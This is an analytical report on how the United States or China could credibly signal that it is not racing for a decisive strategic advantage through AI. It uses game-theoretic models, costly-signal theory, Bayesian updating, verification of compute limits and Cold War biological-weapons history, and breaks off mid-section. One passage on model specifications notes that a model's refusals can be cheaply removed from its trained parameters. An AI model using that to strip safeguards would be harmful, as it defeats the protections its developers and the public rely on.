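# How a State Could Show It Is Not Seeking a Decisive Strategic Advantage Through AI

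## What a decisive strategic advantage is and why a denial is hard to believe

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep that position. The term comes from the debate about advanced artificial intelligence, where some writers expect that the first state to build machines far more capable than people could gain such a lead over every other state, including nuclear powers. As of late 2026, the worry centres on the United States and China. Either government may want to convince the other that it is not seeking such a lead, because a rival that fears permanent subjection may speed up its own AI programme or try to wreck the other's. A denial is hard to believe because a government that was seeking the lead would also deny it, probably in the same words.

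In this report, a racing state is one that is seeking a decisive strategic advantage through AI, and a restrained state is one that is not. A rival cannot directly observe which kind it faces. A restraint signal is an act or pledge meant to show that a state is restrained. Reassurance means lowering a rival's fear of one's intentions, as opposed to deterring the rival with threats.

### What counts as decisive

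Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, credits the exact term "decisive strategic advantage" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom used it to mean technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes a stricter definition from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, under which a state has the advantage if it can get its way through every form of power, military or otherwise, and can keep doing so indefinitely. By this definition, a state does not have a decisive strategic advantage if it could win any war this year but its rivals will catch up in five years, or if it leads in weapons but others can still severely restrict its trade.

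Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines a decisive strategic advantage among nuclear powers as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) adds that the gain in military power must be sudden, because if AI improves it only gradually, other states can run their own projects and keep rough parity.

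### How AI might give one, and the nuclear objection

The most discussed route to such an advantage is automating AI research. If AI systems can design and train their successors, a small lead may compound. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks it plausible that in a rapid "intelligence explosion" a lead of a few months could mean having substantially superhuman systems while a rival has roughly human-level ones. He also claims that the resulting military edge would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

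Patell and Guest list new "wonder weapons", devastating cyber-attacks and very skilful influence operations as possible sources of the advantage, but call all of these speculative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write that AI-based intelligence work might make it much easier to find nuclear warheads, missiles and submarines. A state that knows where its opponent's weapons are can consider destroying them in a first strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report a further fear of a perfect missile defence, which would stop any missiles that survived that strike.

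The obstacle is that even a small surviving arsenal can do too much damage. In a podcast interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the guests suppose that AI gives a country a first strike that is 95 per cent effective. The remaining 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage to the United States. If the arsenal had 600 warheads, for example, 30 would remain. Some states also have systems designed to retaliate even after an attack has disabled their command networks.

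*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the attacker's calculation into a formula. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the victim before it can retaliate, D the damage if it does not, and I the cost of acting. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

When I is zero, an attacker that thinks it has an even chance of success must value victory as much as it dreads retaliation. If it thinks it has one chance in ten, it must value victory nine times as much. The 95 per cent in the interview is a share of warheads, not a value of π, because in this formula a strike that reliably destroys 95 per cent of an arsenal counts as a failure.

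James Fearon is a political scientist who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Rendall and colleagues report his argument that countermeasures could thwart a disarming strike and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Coates also concludes that a decisive advantage is unlikely. Others expect spies to erode any lead before it matters.

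The opposing case is mostly about time, because countermeasures take years to field. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had finished intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine, and supposes that Washington would have been strongly tempted to strike first. In the real Cold War, technology advanced slowly enough for each side to protect its retaliatory force. Automated military research might not leave enough time for that. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another. The sceptics still seem to have the stronger argument, since an attacker would need detection, destruction and defence all to work on the first attempt, with no rehearsal. But the faster AI improves, the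 weaker their case becomes, and nobody yet knows how fast that will be.

### Fear, precaution and preventive action

A rival government acts on what it believes, even while that question is unsettled. Patell and Guest start from the premise that American AI development could provoke extreme preventive measures if adversaries see it as a severe enough threat, even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also distinguishes between whether American superintelligence would disempower China and whether China believes that it would. The two are related, because China watches closely and American projects probably leak, but China's belief could still be wrong in either direction. Influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence, so Beijing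 could underestimate the threat.

A rival's progress in AI is hard to measure. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts AI with a covert Soviet nuclear test in Kazakhstan, which British and American weather aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. AI progress leaves no such fallout, so it can go unnoticed, as it did recently when the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap, capable models surprised Washington. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, so two governments with the same facts may disagree about who is ahead.

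This can easily produce what the political scientist Robert Jervis and others have called the security dilemma, in which one state takes a step to protect itself, another sees a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) notes in its review of the older literature that the problem is worst when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. A large training run looks much the same whether its sponsor wants to dominate or is afraid of being dominated.

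Even guarding a model against theft, which is about as defensive as a measure can be, may make war more likely. Katzke and Futerman point out that if a rival can steal the results of an American superintelligence project, it can keep pace and has less reason to attack. If American security is good enough to stop the theft, the rival loses that option, and force becomes more attractive.

Patell and Guest's appendix gives the arithmetic of preventive action. Write W for what a preventive war would cost the rival and L for what it would lose if another state used a decisive advantage against it, with L larger than W. If p is the probability of that use, the rival holds off as long as

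p × L ≤ W, or p ≤ W / L

So a rival that thinks subjection ten times as bad as war will hold off while p is below 10 per cent. In the appendix, p is the chance that a state which is restrained today turns aggressive later, but the inequality applies whatever the source of the fear. Elsewhere, Patell and Guest list three things an adversary may doubt: whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether the United States would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. Suppose the rival puts the probabilities of these at 50, 40 and 40 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The product is 8 per cent, so it holds off. If only the second figure rises, to 60 per cent, the product is 12 per cent, which is above the threshold. The numbers are invented, but they show how a modest change in a rival's beliefs about another state's programme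 could lead it to choose war, and how modest reassurance could reverse that choice.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy on preventive action short of war. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance with sabotage, from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter the bid, as the expectation of nuclear retaliation deters a first strike. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China has the means to carry it out short of nuclear weapons. Specialists disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is, and Patell and Guest place Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end of the range. The strategy also works only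 if each side can tell an aggressive bid from ordinary AI development, so a state with an innocent programme needs some way to prove that it is innocent, or it may be sabotaged anyway.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

Two standard games in game theory lead to opposite conclusions about whether a rival would change its behaviour if such proof convinced it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Abraham and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, model the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a normal pace and an accelerated one that skimps on safety. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives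 B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risks of uncontrolled AI, misuse and great-power conflict.

The study uses letters only. Putting in A = 12, B = 2, x = 0.1 and c = 1 gives this table, with State 1's payoff first in each cell:

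| Prisoner's dilemma | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 7, 7 | 2, 10 |
| State 1 races | 10, 2 | 6, 6 |

If State 2 holds back, State 1 gets 10 by racing and 7 by holding back. If State 2 races, State 1 gets 6 by racing and 2 by holding back. State 1 therefore races either way, and if it had perfect proof of State 2's restraint, it would simply race knowing that it was unopposed. Once State 2 races, State 1 also bears c whatever it does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* emphasizes this point. A country that waits still suffers the full catastrophe if the leading country loses control of its system, so waiting does not provide the safety that it does in a nuclear standoff.

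Katzke and Futerman think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong picture. Their trust dilemma has these payoffs (the paper prints the two mixed cells in the reverse order, which does not fit its own explanation):

| Trust dilemma | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| State 1 races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each state does best by matching what the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other, so reassurance can affect the outcome. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement, though the threshold is low largely because they set the payoff for mutual restraint at 10.

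They argue against an American race to superintelligence while granting two assumptions of its supporters: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states are informed, rational and mainly concerned to survive. If so, they say, a race invites attack by a frightened rival, raises the risk of losing control of the system, and concentrates power at home so much that liberal democracy might not survive. A state that cares about survival should therefore prefer that nobody race. One of their examples shows how a state's choice can depend on its beliefs about its rival. The United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent, and the chance that China will build one if America does not at 20 per cent. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. If something convinced Washington that the Chinese figure was 5 per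 cent, the same reasoning would lead it to stop.

The RAND model contains both pictures. The expected gain from racing alone, g, equals (0.5 − x)(A − B). When g is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is greater than g, it is what the RAND paper calls a coordination game, with the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. In the example above, g is 4. If c rises from 1 to 6, mutual restraint gives each state a payoff of 7, while racing alone gives only 5. A state then does better by holding back only if the probability that the other will hold back exceeds g / c, which is two thirds here. If c is less than g, that fraction is above one, so a state does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back.

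Abraham and colleagues do not say which side of the line the world is on. They expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until the two countries share an understanding of the global risks and have mechanisms for coordinating. In a repeated version of their game, where each round carries some chance that AGI does not arrive, steady returns from slower development can also sustain restraint, provided that each country can detect the other's cheating. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. Its one-shot game between the United States and China is a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Wonder weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike each make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds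 cumulative dangers such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. The two models differ on the effect of repeated play, but in both a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible.

The weak point of these models for thinking about signals is what they assume states know and want. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same information and the same view of the risks. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security and not hegemony, which is what a rival doubts. Without those assumptions, the two tables can describe two kinds of government. The first table fits a government that dismisses the dangers or badly wants to dominate, and that government races. The second fits a government that takes the dangers seriously and would hold back if it trusted the other side. A restraint signal then has to show which table fits the government sending it. A bare denial cannot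 show this, because a racing state loses nothing by issuing one.

### Three different denials

A government that wants to reassure a rival can make three denials, each addressing one of the doubts that Patell and Guest list.

A state that says it could not get a decisive strategic advantage is making a claim about technology. If Fearon and Coates are right, the claim may well be true, but a rival will trust its own scientists to judge that, and the answer may change with the next breakthrough.

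A state could promise not to abuse a decisive strategic advantage once it has one. Patell and Guest call this restraint, a narrower use of the word than this report's, and they find the promise very hard to make credible when the other side is certain that the advantage is coming. Winter-Levy and Lalwani note, as a hopeful precedent, that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. But a rival may not want to stake its survival on a later government behaving as well.

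"We are not seeking it", the subject of the sections that follow, is a claim about what a state is doing now. Unlike the promise of good behaviour, it is a claim a rival can at least try to check, because present conduct leaves traces in data centres, training runs and laboratories. But if small leads really do compound, a state could gain a decisive advantage without seeking one, so a worried rival will want evidence about where a programme is heading as well as what its government intends.

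## Three tests for a signal: can it be seen, what does it cost, can it be undone

A signal of restraint is informative to the extent that a restrained state is more likely to send it than a racing one. If both would send it, the rival learns nothing, however generous the signal looks. Three tests help to judge this. Observability is how well a rival can check the signal, with its own means or through agreed inspection. Cost is how much a racing state gives up by sending the signal, compared with a restrained one. Reversibility is how quickly and secretly the sender could undo what it has signalled.

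The tests are connected because a racing state that expects to cheat unseen, or to undo the signal before it matters, gives up less by sending it and is more likely to send it. An analyst can therefore start with what a racing state would lose by sending the signal, then ask how a rival could confirm that loss and how long it would last. Finally, the analyst can estimate what share of racing states and of non-racing states would send the signal, and revise the belief about the sender accordingly.

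### Four ways to pay for a signal

A costly signal is a statement or act that leaves the sender worse off, either at once or if it breaks its word. Cheap talk is a statement that takes almost no sacrifice to make, whether or not it is true. The economist Thomas Schelling used game theory in the 1950s to argue that states make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands, as Reiter recounts in *Introduction* (2025). *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares this with a second method, sinking costs. A leader ties her hands by making a public commitment that she would lose support at home for breaking. She sinks costs by spending up front, for instance on mobilizing troops. In Fearon's game, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

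Real acts usually combine sunk costs with tied hands. Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilization costs money whatever happens next and also ties a state's hands by improving its odds of winning a war. Once his model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. These two yes-or-no properties give four combinations, so the theory was missing two kinds of cost, which Quek calls installment costs and reducible costs. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost, and the guards and maintenance in later years are installment costs. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost because a government pays for them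 now but gets some of the value back in lives saved if it carries out its threat to fight.

CSET, a research centre on technology policy at Georgetown University, applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
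| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: the sender can offset the cost by keeping its word | Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

CSET considered many kinds of AI intentions, including those of private companies, and most of its examples show that a developer is careful. A racing state may be careful too, because it would want good testing facilities and interpretable models for its own use. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research into making AI systems obey their developers' specifications. Governments and companies want that research anyway, so paying for it reveals little about restraint. The chip-accounting tools are more relevant here because they could expose activity that a racing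 state would want to hide.

For reassurance, reducible costs have to be ones the sender recovers by keeping the peace, rather than in a war, as with Quek's shelters. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could deposit something valuable, such as AI chips held abroad, with a third party and lose it if it attacked.

### Why honest states have to pay too

The classic theory of costly signals is mostly about threats. Reassurance is harder, for reasons Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. In coercive bargaining, two states dispute something and each wants to look willing to fight for it. A leader who would fight loses nothing by publicly vowing to do so, since she will never face the penalty for backing down. Even the money she spends on troops is useful to her if war comes.

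A state that wants to look peaceful has fewer safe options. It can cut its forces, pass up easy expansion, or buy defensive weapons when offensive ones would be more efficient, but each of these can leave it more exposed to the rival or to someone else. An arms control agreement has to favour the rival to be credible, because otherwise an aggressive state would also sign it to come out ahead. Yoder concludes that peaceful states often hold back from strong signals, and that the weak ones they do send are easy to copy. Mimicry is when a racing state sends the same signal as a restrained one in order to be left alone.

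Public promises of peace are also weaker than public threats. The usual penalty for breaking a public promise is a loss of support among voters or foreign governments, which political scientists call audience costs. But a hawkish public may not mind if its leader goes back on a concession to an adversary. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were smaller for assurances than for threats, or absent. Allies might punish a broken assurance, but only if they disapprove of the change and are in a position to leave.

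Motives are hard to read as well. China may want control of the South China Sea for natural resources and national identity, which matter little to Washington, or for military power and trade routes, which matter a great deal. A state that is hiding hostile aims will offer the harmless explanation. It could disguise the purpose of a new data centre just as easily.

Yoder does not think reassurance is impossible. In models of reassurance, the greediest states often do not pretend otherwise, because they would rather take what they want now. A rival should expect some racing states to mimic a signal and others not to, in proportions that depend on the signal.

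### When the prize is dominance

Patell and Guest model the problem as a formal game with two types of state, which differ in whether they would use a decisive advantage against others, not in whether they are seeking one. The aggressive type, which would use it, is still a good stand-in for a state racing to gain one, and the game shows what happens to ordinary costly signals when the prize is enormous.

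The state knows whether it is aggressive or restrained, but the rival does not. The state sends a signal of size m. The rival sees it and either goes to war or holds off. In a war, each side loses c. If the rival holds off, the state acquires a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it is worth V to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. A peaceful outcome counts as zero for both sides. The examples below use invented values of V = 100 and c = 30.

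Suppose the signal is a sunk cost, so the state pays m whatever it does later. A restrained state would pay up to 30 to avoid a war that would cost it 30. An aggressive state would avoid the same war and also gain dominance, so it would pay up to V + c, or 130. The aggressive state would therefore pay any sum that the restrained state would, so a sunk cost cannot be a signal that only the restrained state sends. Installment costs fail for the same reason, because the state must also pay them whatever it does with its advantage.

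With tying hands, m is instead a penalty that the state incurs only if it uses its advantage. In the basic game this still does not separate the two types, because an aggressive state can make the promise, escape the war, and decide later whether to keep its word. But if the penalty is at least 100, breaking the promise is no longer worthwhile, so both types make it and keep it. The rival never finds out which type it faced, but it doesn't need to know because neither type will use its advantage.

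To get separation, Patell and Guest add a further cost, r, which an aggressive state suffers if it leaves its advantage unused. Such a state may fear that the rival will build equally powerful AI and catch up. An aggressive state now has three prospects:

- refuse to promise, and face a war: −c
- promise, then break the promise: V − m
- promise, and keep the promise: −r

It refuses only if war is no worse than either alternative. That gives two conditions:

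V ≤ m − c, and c ≤ r

With V = 100 and c = 30, the penalty m must be at least 130 and r at least 30. A restrained state can freely accept this penalty because it never expects to incur it. If m were only 120 and r were 40, an aggressive state would make the promise and then break it. Its payoff would be −20, which is better than −30 from a war or −40 from leaving its lead unused. Patell and Guest find that reducible costs can separate the two types only if r is similarly large.

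These conditions are hard to meet. The penalty must be at least as large as the value of dominating the world plus the full losses from a war, and it has to fall on a state that by then dominates the world. The aggressive state must also dread having a lead and not using it at least as much as immediate war. Such governments may exist, but a rival could hardly count on facing one.

The game simplifies by assuming that war always prevents the advantage and that a state its rival leaves alone always gets it. The second assumption suits Patell and Guest's question about a state that can already expect an advantage, but it leaves out signals that would make the state less likely to gain the advantage at all.

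### Growing power and changing minds

Patell and Guest describe two further difficulties, which they call the power-shift problem and the type-shift problem.

The power-shift problem is that a signal sent today has to stay credible after the sender becomes much stronger. A sum that looks huge now might be trivial to a country after advanced AI has transformed its economy. Other governments punish broken promises mostly by refusing to cooperate later, which would not worry a state that no longer needed their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain from it. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since ruling as a hated hegemon could be worse than prospering with a good reputation, but probably too little to make a promise credible by itself. In the game above, if new technology raised V from 100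 to 1,000, the penalty needed for separation would rise from 130 to 1,030.

Yoder reaches a related conclusion about rising powers in general, which is that their good behaviour is poor evidence of what they will do later. A state that is still weak has to behave well whatever it wants, and an aggressive one has an extra reason to do so, because early hostility could provoke opposition that stops its rise. American observers of China faced this difficulty in the early 2000s. AI might shift power much faster and further than an ordinary economic rise does.

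The type-shift problem is that the sender's aims may change. Elections and purges bring in new leaders, and existing leaders can want more as dominance comes within reach. A rival may be sure that the present government is restrained and still fear its successor. If the rival thinks such a change is likely enough, it attacks even after an honest signal.

Fearon also saw that long-term promises bind weakly, because leaders change and the promise is not tied to a particular leader the way a promise in a crisis is. Yoder reports that Fearon thought sunk costs might be the only feasible signals over such long periods. But Patell and Guest's game suggests that sunk costs fail as signals when the prize is dominance. If so, a state that wants to reassure a rival about AI has few conventional tools.

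Repeated signals help a little. Patell and Guest argue that continuing diplomacy can renew reassurances and provide evidence that a state's aims have not changed. Installment costs may have a similar use, which the game does not capture because it has only one signal. If a government has agreed to pay for inspections every year and its successor stops paying, the rival gets a warning, but this is useful only if it comes early enough for the rival to respond.

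### Limits on the means of racing

In the sunk-cost game, the signal fails because it costs both states the same amount, m, and the aggressive state has more to gain, so it can always outbid the restrained one. A signal can work better if it costs a racing state more than it costs a restrained one. The economist Michael Spence's original theory of signalling had this feature. In the definition Quek quotes, the cost of a seller's signal varies with the quality of the product.

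Limits on the means of racing can have the same feature. A racing state needs the most capable AI it can get as soon as possible, which requires compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. A restrained state also wants compute for business, science and defence, but may be able to manage with less.

Suppose being believed is worth 10 to a restrained state, because its rival stops threatening it, and 25 to a racing state, which also gets time to finish the race. Each state sends a signal if it costs that state less than being believed is worth to it.

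| Signal | Cost to a restrained state | Cost to a racing state | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment of 15 | 15 | 15 | Only the racing state |
| A strict compute limit | 6 | 30 | Only the restrained state |
| The same limit, if a racer can evade half of it | 6 | 15 | Both |
| A limit that also hurts ordinary business badly | 12 | 30 | Neither |

The payment is worse than useless, because a rival that took it as proof of good intentions would trust the wrong state. The strict compute limit correctly separates a racing state from one that is not racing. But a racing state would also accept the limit if it could hide enough chips to halve its loss. Being able to drop the limit after a few months might also reduce its loss to 15, so a signal's cost depends partly on how observable and reversible it is.

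The last row is another example of Yoder's problem. A restrained state may refuse a limit because its economy depends on AI, and a rival would be wrong to conclude from the refusal that the state was racing.

The rival can affect these choices too. Yoder mentions a strategy of limited containment, in which a state keeps up some opposition to a rising power whatever signals it receives, so that a hostile power gains less from pretending. Suppose that a looser compute limit costs the racing state 20 and the restrained state 6, and that being believed is worth 25 to the racer and 10 to the restrained state. Both accept the limit. If the rival stays partly on guard, and this cuts both rewards by 30 per cent, to 17.5 and 7, the racer refuses and the restrained state still accepts. If the rival's caution halves both rewards, the restrained state's falls to 5, and it refuses too.

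Limits on means have another advantage over promises, because even a racing state that accepts one gives up some of what it needs to win. In Patell and Guest's game, the state has its advantage before anyone learns whether its promise was good, but a compute limit takes effect earlier, while rivals can still respond. This eases the power-shift problem. It also eases the type-shift problem, because a more aggressive later government inherits a weaker programme. The rival has less to fear from the sender's intentions even if it is still unsure what they are.

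A limit can still fail to cover important risks. Patell and Guest warn that AI without obviously threatening abilities can contribute to research that leads to new weapons, and that today's systems can help build more dangerous successors. A state could also obey a limit on one input and use the other inputs to keep racing.

### How far a signal should change a belief

A signal rarely separates the two kinds of state perfectly, so the rival needs to revise its belief by degrees. The standard method is Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. The numbers below are again invented.

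Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other state is racing. It also thinks 90 per cent of restrained states would send a particular signal, and 30 per cent of racing states would. Out of 100 states like this one, 60 are restrained and 54 of them send the signal. The other 40 are racing and 12 of them send it. Of the 66 states that send the signal, 12 are racing, so a rival that sees the signal should lower its estimate to about 18 per cent.

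If the signal is easy to mimic and 80 per cent of racing states send it, 32 racing states send it alongside the 54 restrained ones. The rival's belief that the state is racing then falls only from 40 to about 37 per cent. The restrained state has made the same gesture and the same sacrifice but has barely reassured its rival.

A difference of this size could decide whether the rival acts. The rival in the previous section holds off only while it puts the chance of subjection below 10 per cent. Suppose it thinks a racing state has an even chance of getting a decisive advantage and using it. Before any signal, the chance of subjection is half of the 40 per cent chance that the state is racing, or 20 per cent. The hard-to-mimic signal lowers this to about 9 per cent, so the rival holds off. The easy-to-mimic signal lowers it only to about 19 per cent, which is still above the rival's threshold.

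A state's failure to send a signal is also evidence. In the first example, 28 racing states and only 6 restrained ones are silent, so the estimated probability that a silent state is racing should rise to about 82 per cent. But if the signal is so burdensome that only half of restrained states send it, 30 restrained states are silent along with the 28 racing ones, and the probability rises only to about 48 per cent. An analyst should therefore ask how burdensome the signal would be for a restrained government before treating its absence as strong evidence of racing.

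Nobody has good data for these percentages, and analysts could reasonably disagree about them. The ratio between the two shares matters most. It is three to one in the first example and barely above one to one in the second. A proposed signal is unlikely to change the rival's mind if an official cannot explain why a racing state would be much less likely than a restrained one to send it.

### Scoring a signal

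The three tests can each take a score of low, medium or high.

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | The rival must mostly take the sender's word | The rival can check with inspections or technical tools that both sides accept | The rival can check reliably with its own means |
| Cost to a racing state | It pays almost nothing, or no more than a restrained state | It loses some speed or capability, but could bear the loss and keep racing | It gives up something it needs to win, which a restrained state can spare |
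| Reversibility | Undoing the signal takes a year or more, and the rival would notice | Undoing it takes months, and the rival would probably notice | The sender can undo it within weeks, or in secret |

A strong signal is easy to observe, would seriously set back a state that was racing for an advantage, and is hard to undo. The time limits for judging how hard a signal is to undo are rough. If AI progress speeds up, a delay that looks safe today may become too short, so the sender should compare the time needed to undo the signal with the time the rival needs to notice and respond.

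Observability depends on what the rival has to check. A state can watch another without its consent using satellites, signals intelligence and its other "national technical means". These may be enough to find a large building, but not to identify the model running inside it. For claims about what AI systems can or will do, Patell and Guest point out that a rival has to confirm both that the systems it knows about are as the sender describes them and that there are no others. The second is often harder, because the rival has to rule out secret data centres. Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which is about AI developers rather than states, discusses a similar idea, "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show.

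Some tools for checking exist already, and others need work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately if governments gave them access. A more technical alternative is an on-chip mechanism that reports the chip's location remotely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judges that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special verification hardware there, and a jointly verified facility that could run checks without exposing secrets. Detailed rules on mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons face much greater political obstacles. Most limits on data centres therefore start with a medium score, and could score higher only where satellites or other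 national means are enough to check them.

Inspection also carries risks for the sender. CSET notes a tension between being transparent enough to signal and protecting privacy and security. A rival that inspects a data centre to check a limit might also learn how to build better AI, so a restrained state may have good reasons to refuse inspection.

One of Patell and Guest's own proposals illustrates the scoring. They suggest that the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave. Observability is low because, although anyone could read a published specification, a rival could not easily tell whether the American military's systems followed it. Cost is also low, since a racing state could publish the specification and train a separate system for its own use. Reversibility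 is high, because anyone with a model's trained parameters can cheaply remove its tendency to refuse requests. Patell and Guest still see some value in the gesture, particularly if laws and institutions made the specification harder to change. Without that support, a racing state could make the gesture almost as easily as a restrained one.

Good scores on two tests do not make up for a very bad score on the third. A government might shut down a cluster of AI chips in full view of satellites, at great cost to a racing programme. But if it could secretly move the chips and restart them within a fortnight, a racing state would lose only that fortnight.

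A signal can also reveal more than the sender intended. Patell and Guest think tighter congressional oversight of secret American weapons programmes that use AI could reassure rivals, but could also lead them to expect new AI weapons and so speed up the competition. Before sending a signal, an official should ask what else a suspicious rival might conclude from it.

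## How rivals have read signals of restraint in the past

A state can sincerely give up something valuable to signal restraint and still fail to convince its rivals, because they distrust it, misread the evidence or have their own reasons to ignore it. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons. At about the same time, the Soviet Union decided to build the largest biological weapons programme in the world. In 1988 the Soviet Union announced large cuts to its army, and a new American administration took months to decide how significant they were.

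### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. American and foreign reporters watched the disposal. Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. Moscow opposed it until 1971 and then accepted it, and the resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. According to a presentation on the Soviet programme by CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, Washington and Moscow deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for verification.

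Sometime between 1969 and 1971, the Soviet leadership secretly decided to create a second generation of biological weapons using genetic engineering, even though Nixon's signal had seemed to work. The programme ran for about twenty years and breached the treaty for most of that time.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) calls distrust of Nixon's decision an important influence on the Soviet decision to build a new programme. It describes a visit in August 1972 by four Soviet officials, led by the health minister Boris Petrovsky, to former American weapons facilities that were being turned into cancer laboratories. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so he saw the building much as the Army had left it. His reaction shows that a tour of a barely converted site can prove little, but it cannot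 explain the Soviet decision, which came earlier.

Better evidence of what Soviet personnel heard comes from interviews with scientists who had worked in the secret laboratories. All of them had to attend briefings where officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. According to CISSM, the officers never presented any evidence. Some scientists found the briefings crude, though Zilinskas thinks military scientists and planners may have believed them.

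The usual story was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. The Americans could not disprove this by letting visitors into a closed laboratory, because the weapons work was allegedly happening elsewhere. Zilinskas reports that the story was still in use under Vladimir Putin, more than forty years after Nixon's announcement.

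Senior intelligence officers probably knew that the American programme had ended. Zilinskas reasons that the heads of the KGB and of the GRU, the military intelligence service, must have seen raw reports of it. But they would not necessarily have told their subordinates or the civilians who made decisions, so a truthful signal could reach the intelligence chiefs and go no further. The GRU had often given the General Staff exaggerated figures on American forces, which helped generals win money for their projects.

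Some American publications also made the false story easier to believe. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's Command and General Staff College led with an article on "ethnic weapons", agents designed to harm only groups with no natural defence against them. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the authorities approved of the idea. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet officers assumed the same of an American journal.

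#### An American deception with no visible effect

The American government was also lying to Moscow about its weapons research. CISSM describes a covert operation, begun in the mid-1960s, that did this through a Soviet intelligence officer working for the Americans and through other channels. After Nixon's announcement, the lies came to include a claim that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The operation continued until mid-1971, when the FBI briefed a group of State Department officials and one of them alerted the National Security Council.

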